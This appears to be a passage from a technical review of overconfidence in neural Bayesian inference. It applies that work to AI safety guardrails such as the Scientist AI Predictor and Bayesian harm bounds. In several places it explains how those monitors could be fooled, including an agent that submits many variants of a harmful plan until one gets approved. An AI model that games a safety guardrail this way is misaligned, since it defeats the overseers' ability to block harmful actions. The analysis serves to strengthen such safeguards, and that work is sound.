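In *Does Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Improve the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference?*, Elsemüller, Pratz and colleagues (2025) tested two versions of domain adaptation, which forces the summaries of real and simulated data to match, on a small controlled problem and a high-dimensional one. Both helped when the real data contained noise or other effects missing from the simulator, but they could fail when the prior was wrong. If the real parameters are mostly larger than those drawn from the prior, the real summaries should differ from the simulated ones, and forcing them to match removes the evidence that the parameters are large.

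This contradicts an earlier claim. *Learning Robust Statistics for Simulation-based Inference under Model Misspecification* (Huang, Bharti and colleagues, 2023) introduced a similar penalty, and the method appeared robust to a shift in the prior's mean. Elsemüller and colleagues note that this conclusion relied on a single observation, and they could not reproduce it in a broader test. A large penalty weight λ can also remove so much information that the posterior returns to the prior.

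Mishra and colleagues use unlabelled data differently. For an exact posterior, Bayes' rule implies that

log p(x | θ) + log p(θ) − log q(θ | x) = log p(x),

which has the same value for every θ. Their self-consistency loss penalizes variation in the left side across samples from the estimated posterior. One can compute it for a real observation without knowing its parameters.

In the ten-mean problem, adding 32 unlabelled observations centred on 3 gave almost perfect posteriors, even for data much further out than any in training. Four were enough for a clear improvement. On real data for air traffic from 15 European countries to the United States, plain NPE was highly inaccurate for many countries. When the self-consistency loss was applied to data from eight of the countries, the network closely matched MCMC for all but one.

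These are the largest improvements in this group of studies, but they come from problems with a known likelihood, which most simulators lack. When Mishra and colleagues used a learned likelihood instead, the method still helped, but its errors were larger, especially in the posterior's width. If both the likelihood and the posterior come from networks, self-consistency alone does not guarantee a correct posterior, because a posterior network that always returns the prior satisfies the condition perfectly when paired with a likelihood network that ignores θ.

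### Which posterior should a robust method recover?

These methods have different goals. The self-consistency loss is meant to recover the simulator's exact posterior given the real data, which Mishra and colleagues see as an advantage because the result is still proper Bayesian inference under the stated model. Robust NPE and domain adaptation are instead meant to cover the real parameter, by discounting the parts of the data that conflict with the simulator. Cannon and colleagues measured accuracy against the exact posterior, but consider it an open question whether that is the right target when the simulator is wrong.

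Suppose θ has a standard normal prior, the simulator adds noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the single reading is 4. That is unusually high, so a robust method might treat the reading as 2.

| What produced the reading of 4 | Exact 95% region (0.61 to 3.39) | Adjusted 95% region (−0.39 to 2.39) |
|---|---|---|
| θ = 3, with ordinary noise of 1 | Covers θ | Misses θ |
| θ = 0, with an instrument fault of 4 | Misses θ | Covers θ |

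The reading is the same in both rows, so no algorithm can choose between the two regions from the data alone. The researcher has to judge whether the prior or the instrument model is more likely to be wrong. Elsemüller and colleagues suggest that adjusting the prior could help when the prior is wrong, but note that choosing the adjusted prior is hard.

The simulator's exact posterior is the better target for checking a network, because it separates the network's errors from the simulator's. But matching it isn't enough for someone who needs a region that contains the real parameter. With the 0.2 offset, a method that recovers this posterior perfectly still has 48% coverage. Raising the coverage without making the region much wider than necessary requires outside information about the instrument.

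## What do these failures mean for AI safety proposals that rely on neural inference?

Some AI safety researchers want to use approximate Bayesian inference to stop AI systems from causing harm. Before an AI agent acts, a separate system would estimate the probability that the action is harmful and block the action if that probability is too high. The single best explanation of the evidence might miss a danger, so the estimate should account for every plausible explanation, weighted by its posterior probability. Nobody can compute this posterior exactly for a realistic model of the world, so the proposals approximate it with a trained neural network.

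An overconfident network may give almost no weight to a plausible explanation under which an action is dangerous, and the system would then approve an action it should block. The results on scientific simulators show that training a network to approximate a posterior doesn't by itself make the network cautious, though they don't show that this failure would happen in a safety system. Each proposal therefore needs some way to bound the network's errors.

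### Where each proposal uses a network

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of designs with three parts. A world model predicts the effects of an AI system's outputs, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification or bounds the probability that it doesn't. Engineers can write some world models by hand, as they do for aircraft controllers, but more complex settings would need a model learned from data.

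Dalrymple and colleagues note that many machine-learning methods are confidently wrong in new situations, and that Bayesian inference over theories would solve this in principle. In practice, a neural network would approximate P(T | D), the posterior over theories T given the data D. They expect the approximation to converge to the true posterior as the network grows or trains for longer. They suggest continuing to train the network during use, or at least estimating its error by sampling.

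They also argue that a safety guarantee can allow for errors in the world model. Suppose a policy provably meets the specification in the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most r at each step. The policy then meets the specification in the real world for n steps with probability at least (1 − r)ⁿ. But this guarantee is only as reliable as the value of r. Over 1,000 steps, the guaranteed probability is about 90% if r is 0.0001 and about 37% if r is 0.001. An overconfident network that understated r by a factor of ten could therefore make a 37% guarantee look like a 90% one. (This calculation and the other worked examples below are original, not published results.)

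*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) shows how to turn a posterior over theories into a bound on the probability of harm. The paper assumes that one of the theories is right, though nobody knows which. A majority vote among the theories could overrule the right one. Always following the most pessimistic theory would be safe, but any far-fetched theory could then block an action. The paper's rules therefore look for a theory that is both cautious and plausible. The proofs assume exact posteriors, and the paper suggests amortized inference as a practical substitute.

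*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes the Scientist AI, a system designed to explain the world and answer questions without pursuing goals. It has two main components, each of which uses a neural network. One of them, the world model, generates theories about causes and effects, ideally each with its Bayesian posterior probability. A theory's prior probability falls exponentially with the length of its description, which favours simple theories.

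The second component, the inference machine, answers questions. It can train on samples from the world model, each of which lists some statements, whether they are true, and which ones cause which. For example, it may be easy to calculate how likely the grass is to be wet if it has rained. Calculating how likely it is to have rained if the grass is wet is harder, because that requires considering sprinklers and every other possible cause. NPE solves the same kind of problem, with a scientific simulator in place of the world model.

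Bengio and colleagues argue in their 2025 proposal that a Bayesian approach avoids overconfidence. When several explanations fit the data equally well, ordinary training may settle on one, while Bayesian training objectives push the network to cover them all. This is a good argument for targeting the posterior, but NPE has the same target and its trained networks are often overconfident. Bengio and colleagues also specify that the world model should be a single network that generates many theories, not a distribution over networks. Their design therefore represents uncertainty about the world but not about the network's own weights.

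*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a more formal argument about one component of the Scientist AI, the Predictor. The Predictor takes a question about statements in ordinary language and returns a probability. Its target is the posterior given a fixed dataset. A preprocessing step has divided this dataset into established facts and claims that somebody made. If the claim that the Earth is flat appears on a website, the dataset records only that the claim was made there, and its truth is a hidden variable that the Predictor has to estimate.

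A guardrail then withholds an answer if, by the Predictor's estimates, giving it would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount relative to giving no answer.

### How an underweighted theory can hide a danger

The 2024 paper by Bengio and colleagues has two main rules. The simpler one multiplies each theory's posterior weight by the probability of harm under that theory, picks the theory with the largest product, and reports that theory's harm probability.

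After enough data, the reported value is provably at least as high as the true probability of harm, provided that observations are independent and come from a fixed distribution and that the prior gives the true theory some weight. The reported value is the harm probability under the theory with the largest product of posterior weight and harm probability. As data accumulate, the true theory's weight approaches one, so another theory can have a larger product only if its harm probability is higher. The proof doesn't establish how much data is enough.

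Suppose only two theories remain. Theory A has a weight of 0.9 and gives an action a 0.001 probability of causing harm. Theory B has a weight of 0.1 and puts that probability at 0.5. Multiplying each weight by the probability of harm gives 0.0009 for A and 0.05 for B, so the rule picks B and reports 0.5. The table shows what happens if a network gives B too little weight.

| Network's weight for B | Product for A | Product for B | Harm probability the rule reports | Average over both theories |
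|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (exact) | 0.0009 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.051 |
| 0.01 | 0.00099 | 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.006 |
| 0.001 | 0.000999 | 0.0005 | 0.001 | 0.0015 |

In the last row, the rule selects A and gives a risk of 0.001. If B is true, the actual risk is 500 times as high.

The rule tolerates moderate errors better than a simple average does. When the network gives B a weight of 0.01, the risk reported by the rule is still 0.5, but the average is already below a 1% limit. Once B's weight drops below about 0.002, the reported risk jumps from 0.5 down to 0.001.

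An error of this size is plausible for an overconfident network. In a normal posterior, 10% of the probability lies more than 1.645 standard deviations from the mean. If the estimate has the right centre but half the right width, it gives those values a probability of 0.1%, the error in the last row. At 70% of the right width, it would give them 1.9%, and the rule would still work. For posteriors as narrow as the uncalibrated ones in the lensing study by Jarugula and colleagues, the probability would be about 0.01%.

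The second rule in the 2024 paper doesn't need independent observations. It ranks the theories by weight and keeps each theory whose weight is at least α times the total weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. (This α is unrelated to credibility levels.) It then reports the highest harm probability among the kept theories. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ the reported value never falls below the true harm probability.

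Dividing α by a safety margin k preserves this rule's guarantee if the network never understates the true theory's weight by more than a factor of k. The exact weight of the true theory stays above α with probability at least 1 − δ, and whenever it does, the network's weight for that theory stays above α/k, so the rule keeps it. In the two-theory example, k would have to be 100. The argument still assumes that each theory's own harm probability is correct, and someone would have to find out what k is.

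A large k also makes the system more cautious, which can leave it useless. Bengio and colleagues tested their rules in a game in which an agent repeatedly chooses among ten actions. The rewards depend on ten hidden values, each 0 or 1, which gives 1,024 possibilities. A reward above a certain level sets off an explosion and ends the game. The second rule blocked almost every action when α was near zero. When α was near one, it rarely blocked any, and explosions were frequent. With a large α, the rule usually underestimated the danger of actions whose true probability of causing an explosion was 50%.

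The agent in this game updated its beliefs over all 1,024 possibilities directly, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of neural approximation. But a larger α discards theories with low weights, and an overconfident network would have a similar effect. Replacing the exact posterior with a trained network in the same game would be a simple way to measure how much overconfidence matters.

### The argument that the Predictor will be cautious

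The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues defines a kind of overconfidence that the Predictor should avoid. Let Q be its answer to a question and P the exact posterior probability. For a small number ρ, the Predictor fails on that question if either

- Q is above 1 − ρ/2 while P is below 1 − ρ, or
- Q is below ρ/2 while P is above ρ.

The Predictor has "epistemic caution" if, for every ρ between 0 and 1, the share of deployment questions on which it fails approaches zero as training compute increases. With ρ = 0.1, for example, it fails on a question if it gives a probability below 5% when the exact probability is above 10%.

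In the two-theory example, the exact average probability of harm is 0.051, but the network's estimate is 0.0015. This is a failure at ρ = 0.05 and ρ = 0.01, but not at ρ = 0.1, because the exact probability is below 0.1. Detecting such failures for rare harms therefore requires a small ρ.

The argument for epistemic caution rests on Assumption 4.13, under which the Predictor converges to the exact posterior on the questions it will face in deployment. More precisely, the share of questions on which Q and P differ by more than some tolerance goes to zero, and so does the tolerance. It follows that the Predictor becomes epistemically cautious (Proposition 4.14). Every failure involves a gap of more than ρ/2 between Q and P, so once the tolerance is below ρ/2, failures can occur only on the shrinking share of questions where the gap exceeds the tolerance.

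The proof is correct, but its conclusion follows nearly directly from Assumption 4.13. The paper requires a training objective that is minimized only by the exact posterior. The NPE objective has this property too, yet NPE networks trained on a finite sample are often overconfident. This overconfidence doesn't contradict the assumption, which concerns the limit of unlimited compute. But the assumption includes no rate of convergence, so it can't be used to estimate how often a Predictor with a given training budget will fail.

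Bengio and colleagues say their paper doesn't cover corrections for finite data and finite compute, or harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little of either. They also caution that any Predictor with finite training may be overconfident on some rare questions, just as a well-established scientific theory can fail when an experiment tests it under new conditions. Epistemic caution also doesn't rule out information in the network's hidden layers that never appears in its answers.

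Assumption 4.13 measures error as a difference between probabilities, while the guardrail uses log-odds. If the exact probability of a catastrophe is 0.0001 and the Predictor's estimate is 0.000001, the difference is less than 0.0001, but the estimated odds are too low by a factor of 100. If the assumption holds, the estimates will eventually become accurate enough for any fixed level of risk, but rarer harms require a much smaller tolerance and presumably much more compute.

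The second is that a small share of failures can still be dangerous if an agent searches for them. Suppose the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful plan in 1,000. An agent that submits 1,000 independent variants of such a plan has a 63% chance of getting at least one approved. Assumption 4.13 formally covers any question that arises in deployment, including those an agent selects, which makes it a much stronger assumption. The 2024 paper by Bengio and colleagues lists as an open problem how to make sure that the agent hasn't learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator. The 2026 paper leaves adversarial questions out of scope.

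### A separate theorem about dangerous Predictors

The main safety theorem in the 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues addresses a different worry, that training might produce a Predictor whose errors combine to let a serious harm past the guardrail. It bounds the probability of this by the largest share of dangerous Predictors among untrained ones with a similar loss, multiplied by the largest factor by which training can increase that share.

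They argue that both numbers should be small, because a serious harm would take many coordinated errors and training never rewards a Predictor for the consequences of its answers. They give the example of a mental-health chatbot that can cause widespread harm only if the guardrail makes 10,000 wrong judgements, 100 for each of 100 users. If each error had a 1% chance and the errors were independent, the chance of all 10,000 happening would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that the theorem itself doesn't assume independence.

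Overconfidence in scientific estimators shows one way that many errors can occur together without a plan. A network that understates unlikely outcomes in general could make a large number of those 10,000 errors for the same reason. This overconfidence isn't evidence of hidden goals, so we can learn little from it about whether a Predictor would develop any.

Overfitting also arises during training. An untrained network whose outputs are all near 50% isn't overconfident, so training could greatly increase the share of overconfident Predictors. The theorem relies on the assumption that training doesn't increase the share of dangerous Predictors by much. Whether general overconfidence is enough to make a Predictor dangerous depends on the harm in question, but ordinary overfitting seems more likely to violate this assumption than errors that happen to combine in a harmful way.

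### Does the evidence from scientific simulators carry over?

The comparison with NPE is closest for the Scientist AI's inference machine. It trains on simulated cases in which the truth is known, so researchers can test it on new ones. For a yes-or-no statement, a 95% region is a crude measure because it can contain only one answer or both. Researchers can learn more by grouping the test statements by the probability the network gives them and counting how often they are true. To show with 95% confidence that actions rated at 0.1% cause harm no more often than that, researchers would need to test about 3,000 such actions and find none harmful.

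A good calibration result would show only that the inference machine matches the world model. Suppose the world model gives theory B a weight of 0.001 when it should be 0.1. Only one training sample in 1,000 then comes from B, and a perfect inference machine would estimate an average probability of harm of 0.0015. It would pass every calibration test on samples from this world model, even though the probability should be 0.051. In scientific applications, an inaccurate simulator causes the same problem.

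Testing the world model itself is much harder. It approximates the posterior for a single dataset, which consists of everything observed so far. Testing its coverage would mean drawing a theory from the prior, simulating a complete dataset from it, training a new world model on those data, and repeating this hundreds of times. Testing sequential methods takes a lot of compute for the same reason, and retraining a general world model would presumably take far more.

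Unlike most scientific simulators, a sufficiently explicit theory lets us calculate the probability of the data, so we could use importance sampling to correct the theories' weights. This is one way to estimate the network's error by sampling, as Dalrymple and colleagues suggest. In the example, 10,000 samples from the network would include B about ten times, and reweighting would bring its estimated weight back to roughly 10%. With 1,000 samples, there is a 37% chance that B never appears, in which case the check would not detect the error. A network with many more theories to choose from could give an important one so little weight that no practical number of samples would include it.

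The failures may not carry over, because the best-understood cause of overconfidence in NPE is a shortage of simulations, and a world model could produce as many training samples as compute allows. This may largely solve the problem for the inference machine, but the range of possible questions would be vastly larger than in any of the benchmarks.

Working with discrete statements avoids some difficulties, such as fitting a smooth density to a prior with sharp edges. But a network can still miss an explanation altogether, much as it can fail to find a peak in a posterior.

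The choice of training objective could matter more. Bengio and colleagues suggest amortized variational inference for the world model, including generative flow networks (GFlowNets), which learn to build an object step by step with probability proportional to a given score. Variational methods often minimise KL(q ‖ p), where p is the exact posterior and q is the network's estimate, while NPE minimises KL(p ‖ q). The two objectives penalise a network very differently for neglecting theory B.

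| Network's weight for B (exact value 0.1) | KL(p ‖ q), as in NPE | KL(q ‖ p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.001 | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| 0 | Infinite | 0.11 |

Both objectives are lowest at the exact posterior, as the 2026 paper requires. But with KL(q ‖ p), giving B zero weight is hardly worse than giving it a weight of 0.001, so training does little to restore a theory that the network has lost. The paper's requirement concerns only the minimum, so it isn't enough to predict which errors an imperfect network will make.

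Evidence from large systems would be more informative than any of these comparisons. But in 2025, Bengio and colleagues noted that researchers had tried the relevant inference methods only on specialised theories, short enough for a network much smaller than those of leading AI systems to generate. So results from simulators can't provide a failure rate for the Scientist AI, but they are a good reason to test its probabilities for overconfidence before relying on them.

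### What would set the safety margin?

Bengio and colleagues respond to concerns about approximation error in the Predictor with four measures: more compute, averaging at run time, abstention and conservative margins.

More compute should bring the Predictor closer to the exact posterior. The fixed dataset defines this posterior, so the paper treats the remaining error as an optimisation problem that doesn't require more real data. This is reasonable, but larger simulation budgets didn't reliably fix coverage in the original study, so a developer can't assume that a given increase in compute has made the Predictor cautious enough.

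The averaging uses a second network, the Explainer, which proposes hidden statements relevant to a question. The Predictor estimates how likely these statements are, and the system averages the Predictor's answers over them. If the Predictor gives theory B the right weight when queried about B directly, but leaves B out when queried about the action, averaging corrects the omission and raises the estimated risk to 0.051. If the Predictor also gives B a weight of only 0.001 when queried directly, the average is 0.0015 however many samples the system draws, because the same network supplies both the weights and the answers.

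Overconfidence also weakens abstention. A system that should decline to answer when its uncertainty is large may answer anyway if its network understates that uncertainty. A harm estimate of 0.0015, for example, looks like a confident judgement that an action is safe. The system would need a separate warning sign, such as disagreement between independently trained networks, and even that would miss an error they all share. Bengio and colleagues also note that their framework assumes abstaining is the safer choice, and that situations where doing nothing is itself risky need a separate analysis.

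The margin is therefore the most important of the four measures. The paper shows that if Q is within m of P, a system can keep the risk below 1% by approving an action only when Q is below 1% − m. It can then approve actions rated below 0.5% if m is half a percentage point, but none if m is one percentage point or more.

In the guardrail, the margin is a stricter limit on the rise in log-odds. Suppose the probability of harm is 0.1% if the system gives no answer and 5.1% if it answers, but the network estimates the latter at 0.15%. The true rise in log-odds is about 4.0, but the estimated rise is about 0.4, so a guardrail with a limit of 1 would release the answer. To catch this case, the limit would have to be 0.4 or lower, which would also block every answer that really raises the risk only from 0.1% to 0.15%.

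The paper says that compute controls the size of the error, but it leaves measuring that error to future work. One idea it mentions is to estimate the error in the predicted risk explicitly, so that the guardrail can be stricter where the Predictor is less reliable. If another trained network makes this estimate, it could also be overconfident and would need its own tests.

Conformal calibration on new samples from the world model could set a margin without assuming the network is accurate, but it would guarantee only an average error rate, and only for questions like those in the calibration set. An agent that searches for plans that will be approved would raise different questions. The calibration set should therefore include plans from an agent that is trying to get harmful actions approved, and the developer would have to repeat the calibration whenever the agent improves.

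Researchers could also estimate k, the factor in the second rule of the 2024 paper, in small artificial worlds where they can calculate the exact posterior. They would measure how far the network understates the weight of each dangerous theory and set k to the largest factor they find. Testing networks of several sizes would show whether k shrinks with scale. Applying the result to a far larger system would still be an extrapolation, and a developer who raised k well above the measured value to allow for this might end up with a guardrail that blocks most useful actions.
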